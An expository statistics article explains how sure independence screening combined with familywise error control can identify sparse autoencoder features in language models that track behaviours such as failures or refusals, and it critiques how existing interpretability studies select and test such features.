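# Sure independence screening with familywise error control for finding features inside a model that track a behaviour

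## Features, behaviours and the problem of testing thousands at once

Sure independence screening is a statistical method for narrowing thousands of candidate variables down to a few. It ranks the variables by how strongly each one, taken alone, correlates with an outcome, and keeps those at the top. Fan and Lv (2008) proposed it in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* for regression problems with far more variables than observations. Some variables will rank highest even if none has a real relationship with the outcome, so a careful analyst then tests the selected variables on fresh samples, limiting the probability of even one false positive, which is called the familywise error rate (FWER).

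Language models now produce data of the same shape. Researchers can read tens of thousands of internal variables from a model while it processes a prompt, and they want to know which variables track a behaviour, such as answering wrongly or refusing a request.

### How a prompt becomes a row of numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token each layer of the model produces a long vector of numbers, its activations. Single entries of that vector tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few active features out of thousands. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, an encoder converts the activation vector $x$ into feature activations

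$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i.$$

Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, which drives most activations to exactly zero. An autoencoder's full set of features is called its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

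An autoencoder gives one value per feature per token, while a behaviour belongs to a whole prompt or response. Researchers therefore pool each feature's token values into one number, using different methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) averages each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) takes the maximum over the tokens that the model generates, to find features of the output rather than the input. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) records only whether the pooled activation exceeds zero.

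The choice of pooling rule affects which features a test can find. A maximum preserves a single spike that an average over a long response would dilute, but some properties of a response never show up as a spike. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained one autoencoder on single tokens and another on the average activation across a whole turn of conversation. One test response wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles. The per-token dictionary, with activations summed over the turn, had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand for its contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur, but it illustrates that no later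 test can find a feature that the dictionary and the pooling rule left out.

The outcome is a behaviour score that the researcher records for each prompt, often just 1 or 0. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, 300 sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other. They scored 1 if the model's next word was the recipient's name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61. A score can also be continuous, such as the log-probability the model assigns to the right answer.

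The data now form a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature. The entry $X_{ij}$ is the pooled activation of feature $j$ on prompt $i$, and one further column holds the behaviour score $Y_i$. In the GPT-2 study the table has $n = 300$ rows and $p = 24{,}576$ feature columns, about 82 for every row.

### What chance alone produces

To test one feature, researchers usually compute a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if no association exists, and call the feature positive when the p-value is below 0.05. If none of the 24,576 features is related to the behaviour, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the expected number of false positives is $24{,}576 \times 0.05$, or about 1,229. Correlation among the features affects how these false positives cluster but doesn't change their average number.

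Looking only at the strongest results doesn't help either. If 24,576 features were independent, roughly bell-shaped and unrelated to the outcome, the strongest correlation among them over 300 prompts would typically be about 0.24. A correlation of that size would be strong evidence of a relationship if only one feature, chosen in advance, had been tested.

Statisticians have two main ways to say how much error they will accept. Let $R$ be the number of features declared positive and $V$ the number of those that are false positives. Then

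$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \geq 1), \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the positives. When no feature is relevant, every positive is false, so the FDR equals the familywise error rate (FWER). When some features are relevant, the two rates can differ. A list of 100 features with 10 errors is acceptable to someone who controls the FDR at 0.1, but a failure for someone who controls the FWER.

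Whether a researcher wants to control the FWER or the FDR depends on how the list of features will be used. If the features will go through an easy further check, a few false positives do little harm, and controlling the FDR keeps more of the real features. If researchers will name and explain each feature, or an engineer will build a monitor on one of them, even a single false positive can do damage. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose FWER control because they planned to compare every significant feature with its published description. Carlson takes a middle course and controls the probability of $k$ or more false positives, with $k$ set by the researcher.

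The FDR is also easy to overinterpret, because controlling it limits the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions of a study, and any one list may have a higher proportion. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, selected 129 features at a target FDR of 0.1 and suggests that a researcher could report that at most 10% of them are false, which is a stronger claim than FDR control supports.

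### Alone, or once the other features are accounted for

Whether a feature counts as a false positive depends on which of two meanings "no association" has. The marginal null hypothesis for feature $j$ is that the feature, taken alone, has no association with the behaviour score ($Y \perp X_j$). The conditional null hypothesis is that the feature has no association with the score once the other features are accounted for ($Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$, where $X_{-j}$ is all the other columns).

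Suppose a behaviour score is feature A plus unrelated noise, and A correlates with the score at 0.5. Feature B is A plus a little noise of its own, and correlates with A at 0.89. B then correlates with the score at $0.5 \times 0.89$, or about 0.45, which over 300 prompts easily remains significant after any correction for 24,576 tests. The marginal null is therefore false for both features. When A is held fixed, the correlation between B and the score drops to zero, so the conditional null is true for B. It is false for A, which still correlates with the score at 0.25 when B is held fixed.

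Declaring B positive is therefore a correct discovery under the marginal null and an error under the conditional one, and more data will not change that. Whether a feature passes a conditional test also depends on which other features are in the dictionary. If B copies A exactly, neither adds anything to the other, so the conditional null holds for both even though the pair tracks the behaviour.

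Trained networks commonly contain units that nearly duplicate each other. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined neurons in Gemma 3 4B (units of the model itself, not of an autoencoder) that a sparse regression had selected as signs of made-up answers. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. When the same candidates were ranked using a different penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons in any dataset stayed near the top.

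*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) measures the difference in a simulation. Some units in its network carried real information about the outcome. Other "shortcut" units added no information beyond those units but correlated with them, because the input patterns were correlated at 0.5. One-at-a-time marginal tests with a correction for multiplicity flagged the shortcut units, and the measured FWER approached 1. Conditional tests on nested clusters of units kept it close to the intended 0.05. The simulation defined errors by the conditional null, so flagging a shortcut unit counted as an error even though the unit did correlate with the outcome, which is what marginal tests detect. Most of what follows about the two-stage method, including whether its guarantees hold, depends on which null the researcher means.

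### The method in outline

Applied to a table of features and behaviour scores, the method runs as follows.

1. Fix the dictionary, the pooling rule, the behaviour score and the null hypothesis before looking at any outcomes.
2. Divide the prompts at random into a screening sample and a confirmation sample.
3. On the screening sample, correlate each of the $p$ features with the behaviour score and rank them by the absolute value of the correlation.
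4. Keep the top $d$, say 50, and drop the rest. Fan and Lv gave conditions under which every truly relevant variable survives this step with probability tending to one, the sure screening property.
5. On the confirmation sample, compute a p-value for each of the $d$ survivors under the chosen null.
6. Correct these p-values for $d$ tests so that the FWER stays at or below 0.05, and report the features that pass.

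The confirmation sample has to be fresh because, even if all 24,576 features were irrelevant, the top 50 would appear to track the behaviour in the screening sample used to select them. Testing only those 50 allows a much milder correction. The simplest one, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.001 for 50 features, compared with about 0.000002 for the whole dictionary.

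Screening leaves fewer prompts for testing because some are used for ranking. With 300 prompts split in half, this loss nearly cancels the benefit of testing fewer features, and a feature needs a sample correlation of about 0.27 to pass with or without screening. The stronger case for screening is in testing the conditional null. An ordinary regression of 300 outcomes on 24,576 features has no unique solution, while a regression of 150 outcomes on 50 features does, although it accounts only for the other features that survived screening.

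### How researchers choose features now

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe the usual practice: rank features by correlation with the behaviour, by difference of class means or by a test on each feature, then try to change the behaviour through the winners. (Whether a feature that tracks a behaviour also influences it is a separate matter, and Guo and colleagues prove that such scores do not in general settle it.)

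CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, selects features almost purely by correlation. It computes the Pearson correlation between each feature and task success across all layers of a model, some 400,000 features for Gemma-2 2B, and keeps either the single most positively correlated feature or the best one in each layer. Cho and colleagues tested the selection by adding the chosen features' directions to the model's activations during generation and seeing whether the score improved. With one feature per layer, the score for refusing harmful requests on the HarmBench test rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. They also permuted the labels and tried random features, and concluded that the gains come from the selection and not from steering as such. This is good evidence about the selected set as a whole but weaker evidence about any one feature in it. The HarmBench sample was 108 prompts, and at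 that size the best of 400,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of roughly 0.44 by chance, under the same idealised assumptions as before.

Differences of means are at least as common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank features by Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation, and keep the top 100. A high rank did not guarantee that a feature tracked reasoning. Across 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features activated when a few associated tokens were inserted into text that contained no reasoning. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) comes closer to a two-stage design. It keeps between 16 and 256 features by standardised mean difference, then ranks them again with a sparse logistic regression. *Where Fake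 Citations Are Made* (2026) starts with sparse regression on 1,769,472 neurons and retains those that reappear in more than 60% of resampled datasets, which is reassuring evidence of stability but does not provide an error rate.

Some researchers do correct for the number of tests. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested all 24,576 features using Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni's, and 146 passed. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys". It activated almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object handed over was "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed 42 of those. The next nine features had nearly the same effect size, as one would expect of features that respond to the same prompts. When the researchers generated new prompts from other random seeds, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but this feature ranked first in only one of five runs. The correction worked as intended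 under the marginal null, but it could not identify which of many overlapping features accounted for the failures.

Enkhbayar's study concerns the conditional null. It uses knockoffs, artificial variables that mimic the correlations among the real features but have no link to the outcome given those features, to find which real features are more strongly linked to the outcome than their knockoffs. The method needed more prompts than features, so Enkhbayar first cut 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter doesn't use the outcome, so no fresh sample is needed afterwards, but it can discard a rarely active feature that matters a great deal.

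Some recent studies also select features on one sample and evaluate them on another. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts, controlling the FDR within each task, and used another 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into three sets, one for the autoencoder, one for selecting features and one for the final evaluation.

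Machine learning researchers have used sure independence screening for purposes other than finding features inside a model. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) applies it across many language models to find tokens whose predictability correlates with benchmark scores. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adapts it to choose a network's input variables.

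As of early December 2026, no published study appears to combine screening by correlation, confirmation on fresh samples and FWER control to test features inside one model. Two studies come close. Carlson tests around ten thousand autoencoder features at once with familywise guarantees, but does not screen them first, and the outcomes are economic, such as which version of a survey a person received. *Localizing predictive concepts* uses a fresh sample, controls the FWER and tests the conditional null on a trained network's own units. However, it groups the units into a tree of clusters instead of screening them by correlation. Its network predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA and has 352 units in the tested layers, while a language model's dictionary has tens of thousands of features.

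## Screening by correlation and when it keeps every relevant feature

Screening by correlation needs one pass over the table of features and behaviour scores. In the version that *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* introduced, the analyst first centres each feature column at zero and divides it by its standard deviation, so that a feature with large activations gains nothing from its scale. (A feature that never activates in the sample has a standard deviation of zero, so the analyst has to drop it before this step.) The analyst then multiplies the transposed table by the column of scores,

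$$\omega = X^{T}y, \qquad \omega_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} X_{ij}Y_i,$$

which gives each feature's sample correlation with the score, up to a factor that is the same for all features. Finally the analyst sorts the features by $|\omega_j|$ and keeps the top $d$.

Screening takes on the order of $np$ operations. The GPT-2 table of 300 prompts and 24,576 features needs about 7.4 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Fan and Lv suggest a shortlist of $n/\log n$ (with natural logarithms) or $n-1$ features, which is 52 or 299 for 300 prompts. Both keep the shortlist below the number of observations, as a later ordinary regression requires. The ranking works with a shortlist of any length, and a longer one is more likely to contain every relevant feature.

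Ranking features one at a time ignores all the correlations among them. Fan and Lv justify this through ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the coefficients:

$$\omega^{\lambda} = (X^{T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}y.$$

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the ridge estimate $\omega^{\lambda}$ approaches ordinary least squares, which is very noisy when features outnumber observations. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda\omega^{\lambda}$ approaches $X^{T}y$. Correlation ranking is therefore the large-$\lambda$ limit of ridge regression, where the estimate has the least noise but does not correct for overlap among the features.

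Many behaviour scores are yes or no. Suppose the analyst codes them as $+1$ and $-1$, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts in the two classes. Because each column has mean zero, the score simplifies to

$$\omega_j = \frac{2n_1n_2}{n}\cdot\frac{\bar X_{j,1}-\bar X_{j,2}}{\mathrm{SD}_j},$$

the difference between the two class means in units of the feature's standard deviation. The two-sample t-statistic with a pooled variance is $t_j = r_j\sqrt{n-2}/\sqrt{1-r_j^2}$, where $r_j$ is the correlation, so it rises whenever the correlation rises. Fan and Lv point out the equivalence for classes of equal size, and the algebra extends it to any sizes. Absolute correlation, the absolute t-statistic and the absolute value of Cohen's d (with a pooled standard deviation) all put the features in the same order, so the theory of correlation screening covers much of what interpretability researchers already do under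 other names.

### The sure screening theorem

The theorem assumes a linear model,

$$Y = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_jX_j + \varepsilon,$$

in which a feature is relevant if its coefficient $\beta_j$ is not zero. Write $\mathcal{M}_*$ for the set of relevant features and $\mathcal{M}_\gamma$ for a shortlist of length $d = \gamma n$. In this model, as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others, a non-zero coefficient means that the conditional null is false. The ranking, however, uses marginal correlations. The theorem therefore needs conditions under which a feature that matters alongside the others also stands out alone. There are four.

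1. The number of features may grow very fast, but not without limit: $p > n$ and $\log p = O(n^{\xi})$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $1-2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how weak the signals are (see the third condition).
2. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. The whitened features $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}x$, which are uncorrelated and have equal variances, must have a spherically symmetric distribution, one that looks the same in every direction. They must also satisfy a concentration property: for any choice of $\tilde p > cn$ whitened columns, forming a matrix $\tilde Z$, the eigenvalues of $\tilde Z\tilde Z^{T}/\tilde p$ stay between $1/c_1$ and $c_1$ except with probability of at most $e^{-C_1n}$. The noise $\varepsilon$ must be Gaussian. Gaussian features meet both requirements on $z$.
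3. The variance of $Y$ stays bounded, and every relevant feature satisfies $|\beta_j| \geq c_2n^{-\kappa}$ and $|\mathrm{cov}(\beta_j^{-1}Y, X_j)| \geq c_3$. Coefficients may shrink as the sample grows, but not too quickly, and a relevant feature's covariance with the outcome must be at least a fixed fraction of its coefficient. This second requirement excludes cancellation, in which the effects of other features hide a relevant one.
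4. The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ satisfies $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) \leq c_4n^{\tau}$. With standardised features this eigenvalue is 1 if all are uncorrelated and $p$ if all are identical, so the condition limits how much the features move together.

If these conditions hold and $2\kappa+\tau < 1$, then for some $\theta < 1-2\kappa-\tau$ a shortlist with $\gamma$ of order $n^{-\theta}$ satisfies

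$$P(\mathcal{M}_* \subset \mathcal{M}_\gamma) = 1 - O\!\left(\exp\!\left(-Cn^{1-2\kappa}/\log n\right)\right).$$

The required shortlist length grows faster than $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$. Weaker signals and stronger collinearity both increase it. With $\kappa = \tau = 0.25$ and 1,000 prompts, $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$ is about 178, ignoring any unknown constant. When $2\kappa+\tau$ reaches 1, the theorem no longer guarantees that a shortlist shorter than the sample size is enough.

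The proof bounds the number of features that can score as high as the weakest relevant one. With overwhelming probability, every relevant feature has $|\omega_j|$ of at least order $n^{1-\kappa}$, and the squares of all $p$ values add up to at most order $n^{1+\tau}p$. Dividing that total by $n^{2-2\kappa}$, the order of the smallest square a relevant feature can have, gives a bound of a constant times $p\,n^{\tau+2\kappa-1}$ features. All the relevant features are therefore in a top fraction of the ranking that shrinks as $n$ grows. The proof keeps only that fraction and repeats the step on the remaining features until there are fewer than $n$.

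The theorem limits only misses, not false positives. If no feature is relevant, $\mathcal{M}_*$ is empty and every shortlist contains it, so the theorem holds even though every shortlisted feature is a false positive. Fan, Samworth and Wu (2008), in *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection*, acknowledge that any screening method has a large false discovery rate by default. They propose a variant that splits the sample in half, screens each half and keeps only the features on both shortlists. If every irrelevant feature is equally likely to make a shortlist, the probability that at least one of them makes both is at most $d^2/(p-s)$, where $s$ is the number of relevant features. For two shortlists of $d = 50$ from $p = 24{,}576$ features, this bound is about 0.10.

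The variant misses relevant features more often than plain screening does. In a simulation with a yes/no outcome and 1,000 independent features, six of them relevant, plain screening kept all six in 99% of runs and the variant kept them in 84%. The variant's bound also depends on an assumption that fails when the dictionary contains near-duplicate features, because an irrelevant near-copy of a relevant feature will be on both shortlists almost as reliably as the relevant feature itself.

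For a researcher testing the marginal null, a feature is relevant if it has any marginal association with the score. Cancellation is then no longer a problem, because a feature with no marginal association is irrelevant by definition. But screening keeps only the strongest associations, so it can keep every relevant feature only if they all fit on the shortlist. In the GPT-2 study, 146 features passed a familywise correction on 300 prompts, so a shortlist of 52 would have dropped at least 94 of them.

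### Correlations that arise by chance

Because the theorem's constants are unknown, it gives no probability for a study with, say, 300 prompts. For planning a study, it is more useful to work out what chance produces. The sample correlation between a score and an unrelated feature is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of $p$ independent values of this kind is roughly

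$$\max_j |r_j| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{n}}.$$

For 24,576 features and 300 prompts, this comes to 0.26. The formula slightly overestimates the value at this size, and a more exact calculation gives the typical value of 0.24 mentioned earlier. The formula depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a dictionary of 34 million features would raise 0.26 to about 0.34.

To make a shortlist of $d$ features, a relevant feature only has to exceed the $d$-th largest chance correlation, not the largest. Under the same idealised assumptions, the fiftieth strongest of 24,576 chance correlations over 300 prompts is about 0.18. A feature with a true correlation of 0.3 with the score then makes a shortlist of 50 about 99% of the time, and one with a true correlation of 0.1 about 9% of the time. If the researcher reserves half the prompts for confirmation and screens on the other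 150, the cut-off rises to about 0.25, and the feature with a true correlation of 0.3 makes the shortlist only about 75% of the time. To keep a feature with a true correlation of 0.1 in 95% of studies, the screening sample alone would need roughly 2,200 prompts.

Chance also creates correlations among the features. A later review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009), simulated up to 10,000 independent Gaussian variables with 50 observations each. With 10,000 variables, one variable's strongest sample correlation with any of the others typically exceeds 0.5, and a combination of five others can correlate with it even more strongly. Variables unrelated to the outcome can then take the place of a relevant one. A fresh sample exposes these substitutes only if their correlation with the relevant variable arose by chance, because a real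 correlation will recur.

The 2008 paper includes simulations with independent predictors, the easiest case. One had 8 relevant variables among 1,000 and 200 observations. The other had 18 relevant variables among 20,000 and 800 observations, which is closer in size to a small dictionary. Fan and Lv conclude that keeping $n/\log n$ variables, 37 in the first setting and 119 in the second, is safe in both, but they then recommend keeping 50 and about 500. A researcher with 20,000 or more features should probably read this as advice to keep several times $n/\log n$. Many false positives also remained in these simulations. Even after further selection by SCAD, a penalised regression that sets small coefficients to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged, the median model had 15 variables in the first setting and 37 in the second, about twice the true number.

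### When predictors are correlated

In a further simulation the outcome was $Y = 5X_1+5X_2+5X_3+\varepsilon$ with noise of variance 1, and every pair of the $p$ predictors had the same correlation $\rho$. Fan and Lv drew 200 data sets for each setting and kept $n-1$ variables. With $p = 1{,}000$, the shortlist contained all three relevant variables in these shares of the runs:

| Observations | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
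|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.5% | 25.5% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 70 | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 97% |

Sample size matters far more here than correlation among the variables. When their common correlation is $\rho = 0.9$, the three relevant variables each correlate with the outcome at about 0.96 and the 997 irrelevant ones at about 0.93. The common correlation raises all of these values to nearly the same level, but the relevant variables still rank highest.

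These success rates are too optimistic for work on language models. The shortlist at $n = 70$ held 69 variables, while a shortlist of size $n/\log n$ would have held 16. The three variables also explain about 99% of the variance of the outcome, and few behaviours of a language model are likely to be explained that well by so few features.

A small change to the model makes screening fail. Fan and Lv set $\rho = 0.5$ and added a fourth relevant variable, $X_4$, which has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with all the others and a coefficient of $-15\sqrt{\rho}$, or about $-10.6$. Its correlation with $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ gives it a covariance of $15\sqrt{\rho}$ with the outcome, which its own coefficient cancels exactly. $X_4$ therefore has zero correlation with the outcome, even though its coefficient is the largest in magnitude in the model. With 1,000 variables, screening kept all four relevant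 ones in 0% of runs, whether there were 20, 50 or 70 observations. With 100 variables and 70 observations, it succeeded in 74% of runs, but a shortlist of 69 out of 100 would include $X_4$ about that often by chance.

Dropping the hidden variable can also make prediction much worse. Fan and colleagues built a yes/no version in which the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10.7% with all four variables and 34.4% without the hidden one. In a more extreme version with 60 relevant variables, dropping the single hidden variable raises the error rate from 9.8% to 46.1%, almost as bad as guessing.

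Wasserman and Roeder (2009), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, express the general problem in one line. For standardised features, the marginal effect of feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j = \beta_j + \sum_{k\neq j}\beta_k\rho_{kj},$$

its own coefficient plus whatever it picks up from the features it correlates with. They give an example with four features and coefficients $\beta = (10,-10,0,0)$. Features 1 and 2 correlate with each other, feature 3 correlates with feature 1, feature 4 correlates with feature 2, and the other pairs are uncorrelated. As these three correlations approach 1, the formula gives $\mu \approx (0,0,10,-10)$: the relevant features appear irrelevant and the irrelevant ones appear relevant. Taken literally, the example is impossible, because no four variables can have this pattern with correlations above about 0.618. The point survives at 0.6, where $\mu = (4,-4,6,-6)$.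 The two irrelevant features still rank first.

With four features this does little harm, since a shortlist of four keeps them all. But in a dictionary, features 3 and 4 could each have two dozen near-copies, and together these would fill a shortlist of 50, leaving out both relevant features.

This kind of cancellation could occur in a language model. Suppose one feature responds to dangerous subject matter and is associated with more refusals, another responds to fictional framing and is associated with fewer, and the two correlate at 0.8 because people often wrap dangerous requests in stories. If their coefficients are $1$ and $-1$, their marginal effects are only $0.2$ and $-0.2$. A researcher who ranks features by correlation could miss both, even though together they predict refusal well.

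Wasserman and Roeder conclude that any method that starts from marginal regressions must assume that such cancellation is limited. Their condition is more direct than Fan and Lv's. It requires the weakest marginal effect of any relevant feature to exceed the $k$-th largest marginal effect overall, where $k$ is the maximum length of the shortlist. It does not require the features to be spherically symmetric. A longer shortlist makes the condition easier to meet but leaves less power for the tests that follow. Wasserman and Roeder had genetics in mind, where variants in a well-designed study are nearly uncorrelated unless they lie close together on a chromosome, so an association at least identifies the right region of the chromosome. We have no comparable knowledge of which features in a dictionary should correlate.

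### Screening again on what is left over

Fan and Lv address cancellation with iterative sure independence screening. The first round screens as before, then fits a penalised regression such as SCAD to the shortlist and keeps the variables with non-zero coefficients. The second round subtracts the fitted values from the outcome and screens the remaining variables against the residuals. Further rounds add variables until the total approaches the number of observations.

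The residuals are uncorrelated with the variables already chosen, so a near-copy of a chosen variable loses most of its correlation, and a relevant variable that was hidden can now be detected. In the four-variable example, suppose the first round finds exactly $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. $X_4$ had zero correlation with the original outcome, but its correlation with the residuals is about $-0.49$, compared with about $-0.35$ for each irrelevant variable. In Fan and Lv's simulations, iterative screening kept every relevant variable in all runs of every setting, including one with 20 observations of 1,000 variables, where plain screening never succeeded. It also did so after they added a fifth variable that contributed no more to the outcome than the noise did. The noise in these simulations was very small, so the results are little evidence of how well the method finds weak signals.

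Yes-or-no behaviour scores do not have simple residuals, so Fan and colleagues measure how much each remaining variable improves the fit of a model, such as a logistic regression, that already includes the chosen variables. Their version can also remove a variable chosen in an earlier round, which helps when a near-copy enters before the variable it resembles.

The 2008 paper left open how far iteration relaxes the conditions of the theorem. Zhang, Jiang and Lan (2018), in *On the sure screening properties of iteratively sure independence screening algorithms*, proved that iterative screening has the sure screening property in linear models without any assumption about marginal correlations. (For the version that can remove variables, they proved only that all the relevant ones are present together in at least one round.) They assume instead that the sample covariance matrix of every small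 set of features has eigenvalues between two positive constants, $\tau_{\min}$ and $\tau_{\max}$.

Near-duplicate features come close to violating this assumption. The correlation matrix of two standardised features with correlation $r$ has a smallest eigenvalue of $1-r$, and the proof requires a number of rounds proportional to $\tau_{\max}^3/\tau_{\min}^4$. A single pair with correlation 0.95 makes $\tau_{\min}$ at most 0.05, which multiplies the required rounds by at least 160,000 compared with $\tau_{\min} = 1$. Even a correlation of 0.7 multiplies them by more than 120, and most of the selected neurons in the Gemma study had a higher correlation than that with some unselected neuron. An exact copy makes the assumption false. The algorithm may still work well on such data, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem would not explain why.

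Whether to iterate depends on the null hypothesis. Iteration searches for features that add information about the behaviour to those already chosen, as a test of the conditional null requires. A researcher who wants every feature that tracks the behaviour would lose near-copies by iterating, whereas plain screening keeps them.

### Testing the conditions on a dictionary

The first condition of the sure screening theorem is the easiest to accept for a language model's features, because the logarithm of 24,576 is about 10, which is small compared with several hundred prompts.

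The second condition fails whatever the correlations turn out to be. If the whitened features were spherically symmetric, each feature would be symmetric around its mean, but an autoencoder feature is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. A yes/no score is also not a linear sum plus Gaussian noise. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover this kind of data, although statisticians have developed other screening statistics for non-Gaussian variables. Screening may still work here, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the theorem.

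The eigenvalue condition depends on how the features correlate. If all 24,576 features had a common correlation of just 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be

$$1 + (p-1)\rho = 1 + 24{,}575\times 0.1 \approx 2{,}460.$$

When signals are strong ($\kappa = 0$), the counting argument limits the number of features that can outrank the weakest relevant one to roughly $p\lambda_{\max}/n$. With this correlation and 1,000 prompts, that limit is about 2.5 times the size of the dictionary, so it excludes no features. Fan and colleagues note that the eigenvalue condition rules out constant correlation of this kind.

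The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so screening may still keep every relevant feature when a large eigenvalue removes the guarantee. In the simulation with 1,000 variables, 70 observations and $\rho = 0.9$, the largest eigenvalue was about 900, nearly 13 times the sample size, yet screening kept all three relevant variables in 97% of runs.

Correlation within small groups weakens the bound much less. If the dictionary consisted of groups of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the largest eigenvalue would be about 50. Fan and Lv expect most covariance matrices to have roughly this structure. Whether a dictionary does depends on whether something shifts thousands of features at once. Prompt length could do so under maximum pooling, since a longer text gives every feature more chances to activate. A prompt set that mixes two languages,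 or code with prose, could have the same effect.

Researchers can measure this eigenvalue without behaviour scores, because it depends only on the features. They can therefore use far more prompts than they could label, and they need to, because a small sample inflates the estimate. Even if all $p = 24{,}576$ features were independent, the largest sample eigenvalue from $n$ prompts would be about $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$, which is 101 for 300 prompts and 2.2 for 100,000. The prompts have to resemble those in the planned study and go through the same pooling rule, because the choice of prompts and the pooling rule both affect the correlations.

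If one factor such as prompt length dominates, a researcher can subtract its contribution from every feature before screening. This changes the question to whether a feature tracks the behaviour among prompts of similar length. Fan and Lv suggest a more thorough treatment, which clusters the variables and replaces each cluster with a few weakly correlated combinations. This reduces collinearity, but screening then selects combinations of features, which are harder to interpret than single features.

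Unlabelled data cannot test the condition on cancellation, because the condition involves the unknown coefficients. A researcher can check it indirectly by picking a few features from the real feature table, building an artificial score from them with known coefficients and realistic noise, and counting how often the shortlist contains them all. Repeating this with opposite signs on correlated features would show how much cancellation the dictionary's correlations allow, and how long the shortlist must be to include the chosen features despite it. The result would hold only for the kinds of signal the researcher built, but the test is still closer to a real study than one with equal correlations and Gaussian variables.

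### An argument for the conditions in practice

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* argues in its appendix that four conditions for sure independence screening are plausible in its setting, though it screens tokens of text, not features inside a model. It uses 32 language models and about 16.9 million tokens in context. For each token and model, it records the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the token. For each of 89 benchmarks, it ranks the tokens by a rank-based correlation between perplexity and benchmark score, keeps the top and bottom 1%, and chooses about 30 of these by stepwise regression.

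The theorem needs the logarithm of the number of tokens to be small relative to the sample size, which here is the number of models. The paper instead offers as support that this logarithm exceeds the number of models. That claim is also false with natural logarithms, which give about 17 for the tokens analysed and 23 for the larger pool they came from, against 32 models. Under the idealised assumptions used above, the best of 16.9 million unrelated tokens would reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.8 with any benchmark by chance.

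The evidence for sparsity is a histogram of the correlations, with a sharp peak in the middle and thin tails. Correlations between unrelated variables also have that shape, so the histogram can't show whether a few tokens are informative or none are. The paper's argument for signal strength is that perplexity reflects what a model has learned, so informative tokens should stand out. That is plausible, but the appendix contains no measurement of it.

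The paper treats cancellation more carefully. It acknowledges that a token could matter only jointly with others, but argues that this is unlikely across such a large and varied set of tokens. It adds that a fully masked token is probably either redundant or very weak, so losing it would do little harm. Fan and Lv's four-variable example contradicts this last claim, because the masked variable has the largest coefficient and no other variable can replace it.

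The appendix does not discuss spherical symmetry, Gaussian noise or the bound on the largest eigenvalue, which is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. The paper observes that some weak models have consistently high perplexity, and it corrects for this after screening, when it compares the finished sets of tokens. A factor that raises perplexity on most tokens at once produces a very large eigenvalue. A common correlation of only 0.1 would make the largest eigenvalue about 1.7 million, while the sample size is 32.

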